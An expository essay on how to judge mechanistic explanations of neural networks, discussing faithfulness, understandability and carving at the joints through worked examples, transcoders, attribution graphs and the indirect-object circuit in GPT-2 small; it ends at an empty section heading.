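# Criteria for mechanistic explanations of neural networks: faithfulness, understandability and carving at the joints

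## What is asked of a mechanistic explanation

A mechanistic explanation of a neural network describes how the trained network computes its outputs, in terms of its internal parts and how they affect one another. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that looks for such explanations. They are needed because training produces a working system but no description of how it works. Engineers choose an architecture and a training procedure, and an optimisation algorithm then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability a "strange science" because its practitioners can read and alter every quantity in the network they study but still do not understand it.

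Three criteria help people decide whether to believe a mechanistic explanation of a neural network and whether it is useful. Faithfulness is how closely the explanation matches what the network computes. Understandability is whether people can grasp the explanation's parts and use them to predict what the network does. Carving at the joints means dividing the computation along the network's own divisions, so that the explanation keeps separate computations separate and treats a repeated computation as one.

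### The parts of a network

A network's weights, also called parameters, are numbers set during training, and they stay the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes as it turns a particular input into an output. The network does this in a series of layers, each of which takes the previous layer's activations as input. The simplest unit in a layer is a neuron, which multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

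A network small enough to write out in full takes two numbers, $a$ and $b$, and returns the larger. It has one hidden neuron, $u$:

$$u = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a), \qquad y = a + u.$$

On the input (3, 5) the neuron's activation is 2 and the output is 5. On (5, 3) the difference is negative, so the activation is 0 and the output is again 5.

Ablating a part means replacing its activation with a reference value, running the rest of the computation, and seeing what changes. On (3, 5), setting $u$ to zero gives an output of 3. Setting it to its average over a set of inputs gives 4 if that average is 1. Setting it to its value on another input, such as (3, 9), gives 9. All three ablations show that the output depends on the neuron, but each produces a different wrong answer, so an ablation result means little unless the reader knows which replacement the experimenter used.

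Most current work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of activations for each one, known as the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

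where $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream on entering the layer and $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention output is in it. The attention module consists of several attention heads. Each head computes how much every token should draw on the other tokens, and moves information between positions accordingly. The MLP, short for multi-layer perceptron, is a block of ordinary neurons that treats each position separately. Because every component adds its output to the same stream, the state of the stream at any layer is a sum of contributions, and a researcher can ask what one particular head put into it.

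Neurons are often inconvenient units of explanation because many of them stand for more than one thing. A neuron is polysemantic if it responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to people, and if changing its activation affects the network's behaviour on all of them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations rather than as a single neuron. Suppose two neurons have activations (3, 4), and two features lie along the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The strength of each feature is the projection of the activations onto its direction. The first feature has strength 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, and the second has strength 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0. Only the first feature is present, but both neurons are active, and each neuron contributes to both directions.

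According to the superposition hypothesis, a popular conjecture, networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so features would have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues treat this as unproven for large language models, and they cite work showing that polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Whatever the cause, an explanation must specify its units. One common form of explanation is the circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour. The components may be attention heads, MLP blocks, neurons or features.

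### Code that could replace the network

In *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Evan Hubinger described his understanding of the views of Chris Olah, who then led OpenAI's interpretability group, the Clarity team. Olah hoped to do the reverse of what a compiler does, turning a trained network into code that people can read. The code might be as large as the Linux kernel, but it would be "faithful to the model and understandable by humans". Olah was hopeful because networks do seem to learn meaningful features, and because he was willing to do a great deal of work, even inspecting every neuron. Hubinger contrasted this with much other interpretability work, which aimed to approximate what networks do in particular cases.

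In a comment on the post, Wei Dai asked whether "faithful" meant that the code must have exactly the same inputs and outputs as the network, or only that it must capture the important elements. An exact match seemed impossible to Dai because networks are continuous and code like the Linux kernel is discrete, and it was unclear to Dai how capturing only the important elements would work.

Gabriel Goh, a member of the Clarity team, replied without claiming to speak for Olah. Goh said that faithfulness lies on a spectrum. Floating-point arithmetic makes exact agreement nearly impossible, and the team was interested in "effectively identical" behaviour. Goh's working definition was an interpretable network that can act as a drop-in replacement for the original with no effect on final accuracy. This definition allows rounding weights and removing those that make no difference to accuracy, but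 it excludes interpretable approximations of the network, which Goh said the team was not interested in creating. On continuity, Goh said that the code would be numerical and that people can understand numerical algorithms, such as SIFT, a hand-designed method for finding and describing distinctive points in an image.

The two halves of Goh's answer do not quite match, because equal accuracy is a much weaker condition than effectively identical behaviour. Suppose a network and its replacement each classify 90 of 100 images correctly. If their errors fall on different images, they disagree on 20. The replacement is then a poor guide to what the network will do with a particular image, although their accuracy is the same. A stricter test compares their outputs on each input.

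Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept more approximation than Goh does. They cite the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's remark that people only ever interpret a network at some scale of precision, and add that someone also has to choose the metric that defines precision. A rough explanation may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, but a guarantee about a safety-critical system requires a much more precise one. This seems right, and it places Goh's no-loss standard at the strict end of a range. It also means that a claim of faithfulness is incomplete until its author states the error and how they measured it.

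### The same outputs by different steps

Goh's definition has a second gap, since it concerns only what comes out of the network. Suppose someone explains the larger-of-two network with a rival formula:

$$v = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b), \qquad y = b + v.$$

The rival is a false account of how this network works, even though it returns the right answer for every pair of numbers and could replace the network without any loss of accuracy. On (3, 5), the rival's hidden value is 0, while the network's neuron has an activation of 2. If the rival were correct, zeroing the hidden value would leave the output at 5, but in the network the output drops to 3. Rounding weights and deleting idle ones starts from the original network, so most of the original steps would probably survive, but Goh's definition as worded does not require them to.

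Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the two standards behavioural faithfulness and explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. An explanation $E$ is explanatorily faithful to a model $M$ over a data distribution $D$ to the extent that the intermediate activations $s_i$ given by $E$ at each layer $i$ closely match the activations $x_i$ of $M$, for inputs from $D$. The rival formula in the example is perfectly faithful behaviourally but not explanatorily, because it gives $s = 0$ where the model has $x = 2$.

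Under this definition, faithfulness is a matter of degree and depends on the data. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) builds on both points. The choice of data can matter a great deal. If every test pair consisted of two equal numbers, both hidden values would always be 0 and the rival would pass in full. The definition also requires each stage of an explanation to correspond to a place in the network. A three-step algorithm proposed for a forty-layer model gives no values for most layers, so whoever proposes it must first specify which internal states the steps refer to.

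The same authors set four conditions for an explanation to count as mechanistic. It must be model-level, meaning that it explains the network that turns a prompt into probabilities for the next token, not the surrounding system with its sampling rule and tools. It must be ontic, meaning that it is built from real entities. Saying that a pen fell off the desk because the aether pushed a bottle into it gives a causal chain but fails this condition, because there is no aether. The explanation must also be causal-mechanistic, giving a continuous chain from cause to effect. Explaining a cube's weight by its tungsten atoms names real things but gives no such chain. Explaining a heated rod's expansion by the law that metals expand when heated cites a regularity, whereas describing how its atoms vibrate harder and move apart gives the mechanism. Finally, the explanation must be falsifiable, meaning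 that some possible observation would show it to be wrong.

These conditions determine which explanations belong to the field but do not rank them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the question of what makes an explanation good to further work, and one of their examples shows how much remains open. For any input $x$, the complete trace of the network's arithmetic is a "straightforward explanation" of the output $y$, and it amounts to a formal proof that $f(x) = y$. The trace is as faithful as an explanation can be at every layer, but it is neither concise nor illuminating.

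### Why no criterion stands in for another

A neuron-by-neuron description of the whole network extends the trace to all inputs. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) use it as their example of an undesirable decomposition. They grant that it describes the network's behaviour with perfect accuracy, but object that it is unnecessarily long, has polysemantic components and fails to carve the network at its joints.

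If an MLP block has 4,000 neurons and its residual stream has 1,000 dimensions, each neuron has 1,000 incoming weights and 1,000 outgoing ones, so a description that lists every weight contains 8 million numbers. A person reading one number per second without a break would need about three months to read the description of this block alone.

Length is not the only objection to the neuron-by-neuron description, since Olah was ready to accept code the size of the Linux kernel. Programmers divide a program that large into functions with separate jobs, so a person can read one function and learn something. The neuron-by-neuron description isn't divided this way. Braun and colleagues imagine a network that stores the fact that the sky is blue in a single mechanism spread over neurons in several layers. A list of neurons would scatter that fact across many entries, each of which might also contain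 pieces of unrelated mechanisms.

The phrase "carving at the joints" comes from Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates recommends dividing things "where the natural joints are" instead of breaking parts like a bad carver. He praises bringing together what belongs together as much as dividing. According to Slater and Borghini in *Lessons from the Scientific Butchery*, the phrase is now usually applied to science's success in identifying distinct kinds of things, though philosophers dispute whether nature has such joints.

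In interpretability, carving a network at its joints is a practical difficulty. Lee Sharkey and colleagues, in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), ask how best to do it and argue that the obvious candidates for a network's natural parts (neurons, attention heads and layers) are all poor ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) also notes that these components often don't map cleanly onto meaningful roles.

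Carving at the joints is an easy criterion to leave out. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists faithfulness, legibility and coverage (whether the explanation stays useful beyond the examples that led to it). Barez and colleagues propose evaluating attribution faithfulness, completeness, stability, causal validity and human interpretability. Neither list includes whether an explanation divides the network in the right places. The closest criterion is specificity, which Barez and colleagues place under causal validity. It compares how much intervening on a component affects the target behaviour with how much it affects a set of other behaviours.

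An explanation can be faithful and readable but still badly divided. Consider a network that returns the larger number from each of ten unrelated pairs. It could be explained by a list of cases, each giving which number is larger in every pair, which neurons are active and with what values, and what the network outputs. Every case is easy to read and every activation is correct, but there are $2^{10}$, or 1,024, cases, because the list treats ten independent comparisons as one joint event. A well-divided explanation has ten lines, one for each comparison. A better one describes the comparison once and notes that the network applies it ten times, much as a convolution applies one small detector all over an image. *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks* (2026) makes the same point with a cruder construction, in which the entire network is copied several times and the copies are called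 components. This preserves every prediction but doesn't divide the computation into distinct parts.

Explanations that are readable but false are more common and probably more dangerous. "The network returns the second number" is a simple summary of the larger-of-two network. It is correct whenever $b$ is at least as large as $a$, so a tester who used only such inputs would see no errors, but it fails on (5, 3). Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe such explanations as just-so stories that match a network's behaviour on part of its data, and they point out that language models' accounts of their own reasoning do not reliably describe the process behind the output. Barez and colleagues see a bias in the field towards persuasive explanations over faithful ones, because researchers often demonstrate how informative their results are to people and give less attention to whether those results match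 the underlying mechanism.

An explanation can divide a network into the right parts without being faithful or understandable. Someone could correctly split the ten-pair network into ten comparisons but wrongly describe the fourth as returning the smaller number. Even if the division and the description were both correct, people might still not understand the parts. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use the term "alien concepts" for concepts that a network depends on and that nobody can translate into human terms. How many there are is an open question. Olah conjectured in 2019 that concepts become crisper as models improve, up to roughly human-level performance, and then stay crisp but become alien. Daniel Filan, later reviewing *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, found the evidence thin. Filan argued that image classifiers appear to use concepts close to human ones, but that it is hard to be confident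 about that without knowing how the networks construct them. Filan also argued that even a familiar concept may be hard to recover from the weights.

"Faithfulness" means different things in different papers. In parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into components, Braun and colleagues use it to mean that the components add up to the original weights. This is stricter than behavioural faithfulness, since different weights can produce the same behaviour. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) calls this property "parameter-faithful" and uses "mechanistically faithful" for the further requirement that the components that matter on an input reproduce the network's output on that input, whichever of the other components are included with them.

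It is sensible to check faithfulness first, because a clear and well-divided account of something the network does not do is worth very little. This check requires an explanation precise enough to run in the network's place, and it must cover the intermediate steps as well as the outputs. Understandability comes second because testing it takes human readers' time. The third check is whether the explanation divides the computation well, keeping independent computations separate and treating a repeated one as a single thing. More than one explanation may pass all three checks, in which case the judge still has to choose among them.

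## Writing the explanation so that it can be run

The first step in judging an explanation is to turn it into a function that takes an input and returns numbers to compare with the network's. The statement "these neurons detect curves" may be true, but it can't replace part of a network because it doesn't give the activation for a faint curve or a sharp corner.

The author must also state which inputs and which behaviour the explanation covers. In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, a language model completes "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". An explanation might cover one sentence template or every sentence that mentions two people. The behaviour might be that the model ranks "Mary" above "John", or it might be the probability of every possible next token. If the model gives "Mary" 60% and "John" 10%, while the explanation gives them 30%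 and 20%, the explanation is right about the ranking but badly wrong about the probabilities. An author who hasn't stated the scope in advance can dismiss any failure as outside it.

### The forms an explanation can take

For the fourth pair, the ten-pair network computes $u = \mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$ and returns $a + u$. Someone could explain this output in at least four ways.

One way to write an explanation that can be run is to name a circuit, here the single neuron $u$, and give a rule for everything outside it, such as setting the other nine neurons to zero. The rule is part of the explanation. This commits the author to the claim that nothing outside $u$ matters for this output. It doesn't explain what $u$ computes, because running the explanation still uses the network's own weights.

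Another way is to write an algorithm, such as "find how far $b$ exceeds $a$, counting zero if it doesn't, and add that to $a$". The algorithm runs without the network, but it needs an alignment map, a function that matches the network's internal states to the algorithm's variables. Without a map, the author makes claims only about outputs. If the map pairs the excess with $u$, the author is committed to $u$ being 2 on (3, 5), and to a particular output when an interchange intervention sets $u$ to its value on another input.

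A replacement model is a second, more readable network trained to stand in for parts of the original. Optimisation finds its weights, and people label its parts afterwards. It gives a value for every part on every input, including inputs that nobody has looked at. The labels are a separate claim, and they can be wrong even when the values are right. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from a language model doing addition, in which the researchers thought a feature meant "the sum ends in 5" when it actually meant "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9".

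The most demanding form of runnable explanation is a set of weights written by hand. The author derives every weight from the claimed algorithm, so training cannot compensate for a misunderstanding.

### Curve detectors written by hand

The best-known hand-written case concerns InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a family of neurons in one of the network's early layers that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to one orientation, and together they cover the full range of orientations.

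The researchers read an algorithm off the weights. The first layers detect small oriented edges, later ones combine these into lines and small curves, and the curve detectors combine those into larger curves. The connection from an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation is a 5 × 5 grid of weights, with strong positive weights arranged in the shape of the curve. The later neuron therefore responds when small curves lie along the path of a larger one. The researchers didn't understand the role of many smaller weights.

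*Curve Circuits* (2021), by Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and colleagues, tests this reading. Olah built an artificial version of the curve detectors, setting the weights from the algorithm without looking at the originals, and Cammarata then expanded on it. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) describes a small Python program that filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. The result has around 50,000 parameters.

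As a much smaller example of writing weights by hand, we can detect a vertical line in a 3 × 3 patch of brightness values by setting the middle column's weights to 1 and the other six to −0.5, then applying ReLU. A bright vertical line down the middle on a dark background gives 3. A horizontal line across the middle gives 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and a uniformly bright patch gives 3 − 3 = 0. Each weight was chosen for a reason that anyone can check.

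The researchers compared the artificial neurons with the natural ones by measuring how both responded to synthetic drawings of curves. They used drawings because clear curves are rare in photographs, photographs don't come with labels for radius and orientation, and a drawing program can vary one property at a time. Across a range of radii and orientations, the artificial neurons "approximate the natural ones". That is a weaker match than the "effectively identical" behaviour that Goh, who co-wrote the article, wanted.

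The match failed for colour and texture. Natural curve detectors respond to a curve largely regardless of its colour, brightness or surface, but the artificial ones did not. Cammarata had found that shape neurons in the early layers take in more and more information about texture and colour, which an algorithm stated in terms of lines and curves leaves out. The 3 × 3 detector also leaves out colour, so it outputs 0 for a red line on a grey background of equal brightness.

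This is still strong evidence. Someone with a wrong idea of how the network detects curves would be unlikely to write 50,000 weights that produce much the same responses to drawn curves as the originals. The artificial detector's success also suggests that the small weights nobody understood are not essential for detecting plain curves. But it supports the algorithm only for drawn curves, and detecting curves in photographs takes something more. The evidence that the network takes the same steps comes from the earlier reading of the original weights, not from the artificial detector.

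People must understand the neurons before they can write a replacement by hand. Olah estimated in 2020 that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, and said that no one fully understood any non-trivial network. Language models have billions of parameters, so researchers now mostly train the replacement instead.

### Transcoders

A transcoder is a substitute for one MLP block, trained to predict the block's output from its input. It has many more units, called features, than the block has neurons, but training pushes it to use only a few of them on each token. A sparse autoencoder instead splits the activations at one point into features and rebuilds the same activations, so it describes what the network represents there but doesn't replace a step of computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) trained transcoders on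 language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found them at least on par with sparse autoencoders in sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability.

In *Circuit Tracing*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic used cross-layer transcoders, whose features read from one layer and can write to that layer's MLP output and every later one. If $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, the feature activations $a^\ell$ and the predicted MLP output $\hat{y}^\ell$ are

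$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^\ell x^\ell), \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell} a^{\ell'}.$$

JumpReLU keeps a number if it is above a threshold and sets it to zero otherwise. Training minimises the squared difference between $\hat{y}^\ell$ and the true output $y^\ell$, summed over layers, plus a penalty for active features.

Ameisen and colleagues trained these on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was a commercial model at the time. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with 88 active on an average token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Haiku, a transcoder with 30 million features had 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

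To measure how much of the 18-layer model's behaviour survives, which reconstruction error does not show, the researchers replaced every MLP output with the transcoder's prediction and left attention running as usual. Errors in early layers could therefore affect the inputs to later ones. The modified model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The match is probably higher on ordinary text, because the test excluded easy tokens and kept only those that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. However, a match required only the same top token, not similar probabilities.

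### The method in 2026

The 50% figure is still the standard one. Barez and colleagues cite it in their November 2026 survey as the result of replacing the activations completely. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen describe how several groups have re-implemented the tools for open models, and *CLT-Forge* (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder with 65,536 features per layer for Llama-3.2-1B in 17 hours on one machine with eight GPUs.

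Image models show a similar loss when the replacement is complete. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found that an image classifier stayed close to its normal performance when transcoders replaced only the late layers, but degraded when they replaced all layers at all positions. *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 MLPs it targeted in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell], with no correction for errors. The new images kept the overall composition, object placement and style, but textures, small objects and sharp edges changed.

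*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested transcoders against the network's own neurons. It kept only the most active neurons in each MLP and passed the result through one trained linear map. It then used KL divergence to measure how far each replacement's next-token probabilities were from the original model's. The pruned neurons beat transcoders on this score, although transcoders reconstructed the MLP's output much better. So some of what a transcoder reconstructs makes no difference to what the model does, and low reconstruction error is a poor substitute for testing behaviour.

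The transcoders did have an advantage on fine-grained concepts. For particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature's strongest example contained the phrase about 76% of the time, while the best neuron's strongest example almost never did.

### Error terms and attribution graphs

Since the full replacement is so often wrong, Ameisen and colleagues study individual prompts with a corrected version. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* calls the uncorrected version a full replacement model and the corrected one a local replacement model. To build the local model, a researcher runs the original model on the prompt and records its attention patterns (how much each token draws on each other token) and the numbers by which it rescales activations between steps. The local model keeps both fixed. The researcher also records an error term for every layer and token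 position, equal to the MLP's true output minus the transcoder's prediction. If one number in the true output is 10 and the transcoder predicts 8.5, the error term adds 1.5.

With these corrections, the local model reproduces the original's output exactly, but this is not evidence that the transcoder is good. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the error terms absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture. If the transcoder always predicted zero, the local model would still match exactly, but the error term would be 10 instead of 1.5. A judge should therefore check how much of the result passes through the error terms.

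An attribution graph is a map of the local model on one prompt. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the candidate outputs. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is $A_{s \to t} = a_s w_{s \to t}$, the source's activation times the weight between them. Because attention and rescaling are fixed, the edges into a feature add up to its input before the threshold. If two features contribute 3 and −0.5 and an error term contributes 0.5, the feature's input is 3.

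One graph in *Circuit Tracing* shows how the research model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features that promote each word's first letter in the right position, and these feed a feature for saying "DAG". The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges, so the researchers prune it. On another acronym prompt, pruning from 236 nodes to 55 reduced the graph's completeness score from 0.87 to 0.70. This score is roughly the share of the important nodes' inputs that comes from tokens and features rather than from error terms or pruned nodes.

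A stricter measure, the replacement score, is the share of influence on the output that the graph traces back to the prompt's tokens. On one example, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 and a set of per-layer transcoders scored 0.37. *CLT-Forge* reports scores of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, but both models are small. These scores also describe graphs of corrected models, so they do not mean that 80% of the behaviour would survive without the corrections.

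### What the graph needs from the network

An attribution graph cannot be run without the original network. Changing "Digital" to "Medical" in the acronym prompt means running the original again to get new attention patterns, rescaling numbers and error terms. The full replacement model can take a new prompt, but it still uses the original's attention heads and lacks the error terms that made the match exact. Neither is the complete, readable code that Olah hoped for.

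Because the attention patterns come from the original model, the graph leaves out why the model attends where it does. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the graph traces this to the earlier token "Sally", but it doesn't show that the model attends to that token because it follows an earlier "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph shows information flowing from the letter B but not how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The researchers say that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially useless".

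Error terms hide other steps, since nothing in the graph feeds into them. When a user asked Haiku for malware in scrambled capitals and misspellings, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. The graph also omits inactive features by default. Haiku has "can't answer" features that switch off when it recognizes a famous name, so an explanation of why it answers a question about Michael Jordan has to include why those features are inactive. The researchers found them only by comparing the prompt with one about an invented "Michael Batkin".

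### Perturbing the original

If exact agreement is guaranteed, the evidence for an explanation has to come from another test. Ameisen and colleagues change a feature's activation inside the original network and check whether the effects match the graph. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph for Haiku shows one pathway that computes the final digit and another that computes the rough size. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final digit 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The tens digit stayed the same, and the new final digit is the last digit of 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for the 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92. The two pathways look real, but the account of what happens within them is only approximate.

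In a broader test on 20 prompts, the researchers ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effects on downstream features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence assigned in the graphs, where 1 would mean exactly the same order. This is good but not decisive evidence. With attention held fixed, a direct effect of one feature on the next is almost bound to appear, so the informative effects are those further along the chain. The case-study interventions are also coarse. The researchers usually changed several related features at once, and they often chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

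They also made the same changes in the original model and the local replacement model and compared the results. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means the same direction). After that, the discrepancies grew considerably from layer to layer. One or two steps in a graph are therefore better supported than a long chain.

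### Whether a different form computes differently

A transcoder is a different kind of function from the MLP it replaces, so it could match the MLP's outputs but compute them in a different way. Suppose a network computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(b - a)$, and in every training pair $b$ either exceeds $a$ by exactly 2 or doesn't exceed it at all. A replacement that returns 2 whenever $b$ is larger, and 0 otherwise, has no error on the training data. On $(a, b) = (3, 9)$, the network computes 6 but the replacement returns 2.

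Features that write to many layers can also hide a network's intermediate steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (ICML 2026) shows this in a small network with known weights. The network computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. Its first layer compares each pair and its second layer combines the results. With enough pressure towards sparsity, a cross-layer transcoder reproduced the network's output on all 16 possible inputs without activating any second-layer features. Its first-layer features responded to whole combinations of inputs and wrote the final output directly. On an input where both pairs differ, blocking one pair's result between the layers changes the real network's output from 1 to 0, but the output of the transcoder's circuit does not depend on that step.

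The training penalty helps explain this. In Anthropic's version, it depends on the length of all of a feature's output weights, treated as one vector. A feature that writes with strength 1 to four layers has a length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, whereas four features that each write with strength 1 to one layer have lengths adding up to 4. Reusing an early feature therefore incurs a smaller penalty than representing the later steps separately. Ameisen and colleagues had seen a possible case on a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark. Per-layer transcoders showed features for the city and the country reinforcing each other through several layers, while the cross-layer graph collapsed the chain.

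Ameisen and colleagues reply that two parts of the training limit how far the replacement can diverge. It uses a broad range of text, and it makes the transcoder match the MLP's output at every layer, not just the final answer. The second part helps somewhat, since it would expose the rival formula for the larger of two numbers. But the small network above met that condition too, and its transcoder still skipped a step. Ameisen and colleagues accept that training gives no guarantee, so they test mechanisms afterwards in the original. They also note that the rest of their method works with per-layer transcoders or plain neurons, although the chains are longer. The average path is 3.7 steps for per-layer transcoders and 2.3 for cross-layer ones.

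Using one transcoder per layer removes the shortcut across layers, but the transcoder still differs in form from the MLP. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 open-source transcoders and found that many of the features active in late layers were near-copies of single neurons in the original MLP. These were the features that responded to small changes in the input as the MLP does. Most of the others did not reappear when the researchers retrained the transcoder from a new random start. At a width of about a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in a second run. A feature that disappears on retraining may still be a readable summary of something in the network, but it needs its own intervention test before anyone treats it as one of the network's parts.

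## Substituting a circuit and scoring the behaviour it recovers

A circuit uses the network's own weights, so the hard part of testing it is switching off everything else. Because later components take their inputs from earlier ones, a tester who removes an attention head has to supply a value to replace its output.

The usual test goes like this:

1. Choose prompts that bring out the behaviour, and a number that measures how strongly the network shows it.
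2. Keep the circuit, letting the parts that belong to it compute as usual.
3. Replace the output of every part outside the circuit with a reference value.
4. Run the altered network on the prompts, and run the intact network on the same prompts.
5. Compare the two results.

### The indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small

Researchers have tested the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small more than any other circuit in a language model. GPT-2 small is a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the parts of the model that perform the IOI task. They generated sentences from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects.

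The measure was the logit difference, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before it turns all the scores into probabilities. The difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

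A simple algorithm for the task would be to find the names, discard any name that appears twice, and output the one that remains. To find the heads responsible, the researchers worked backwards from the output using a method they call path patching. They replaced one head's output with its value on a prompt with different names, but only along the direct route to a chosen later component, and measured how far the logit difference fell. They found 26 heads in seven groups, which do the following in "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

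| Group | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction heads | 4 | Produce the same signal by another route, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Carry the signal to the last token and steer the name movers away from "John", the subject (S) |
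| Name mover heads | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Copy the name when the ordinary name movers are out of action |

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of each head outside it with that head's average output over prompts that contained three unrelated names, so that no name was repeated. They define faithfulness as $|m(M) - m(C)|$, where $m$ is the average logit difference, $M$ the model and $C$ the circuit. The gap was 0.46, so the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference.

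That figure reflects the work of the 26 heads and every MLP block, because the researchers left the MLPs in place. When they ablated all the MLPs after the first layer, the logit difference fell to −1.1, so the model gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one. The circuit explains how GPT-2 small moves names around, but not what the MLPs contribute.

### Completeness and minimality

A circuit can match the model's score while omitting components the model uses. Suppose a network contains two separate circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$. Either one alone produces a logit difference of 4, and so do both together. An explanation that names only $C_1$ then scores perfectly. A tester can expose the omission by ablating $C_1$ in both the explanation and the network. The explanation has nothing left and scores 0, while the network still scores 4 because $C_2$ is intact.

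Wang and colleagues turned this into a criterion. A circuit is complete if, for every subset $K$ of its parts, the incompleteness score

$$|m(C \setminus K) - m(M \setminus K)|$$

is small. Here $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without $K$, and $M \setminus K$ is the model without it. Since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, the researchers tried only a sample. Random subsets and whole groups of heads gave small scores. But a greedy search, which added heads to $K$ one at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible, found scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The circuit therefore fails the criterion as they define it. The subsets that exposed the failure mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not say what was missing.

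GPT-2 small has the redundancy that makes this test necessary. When the researchers ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. This is how they discovered these backup name movers. They suspect that dropout, which disables random parts of the network during training, made the model robust to such losses.

A "naive" circuit without the backup and negative heads had a logit difference within 0.1 of the model's, while the full circuit's was off by 0.46. Anyone choosing by faithfulness alone would have picked the naive circuit, even though tests with random subsets and group ablations easily showed that it was incomplete.

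Minimality is the opposite requirement, that the circuit contain nothing it could do without. For every part $v$ there must be some subset $K$ of the other parts for which

$$|m(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - m(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. The subset is needed because removing one of several redundant heads may change nothing. With three of the four S-inhibition heads already gone, for example, removing the last one (labelled 8.10) cuts the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. The change of 0.77 is 22% of the model's 3.56. For the weakest backup heads the figure is only about 1%. Every head passes, but the bar is low, since the researchers could pick whichever subset made each head look most important.

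The explanation also predicted a weakness in the model. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, then repeating the right name too should make it err more often. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the rate at which the model preferred the wrong name from 0.7% to 23.4%. Adding another mention of John, the wrong name, instead lowered the rate to 0.4%. The researchers grant that someone could have found such sentences without the circuit, but the result is still good evidence that the model relies on detecting duplicates.

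### What to put in place of the missing parts

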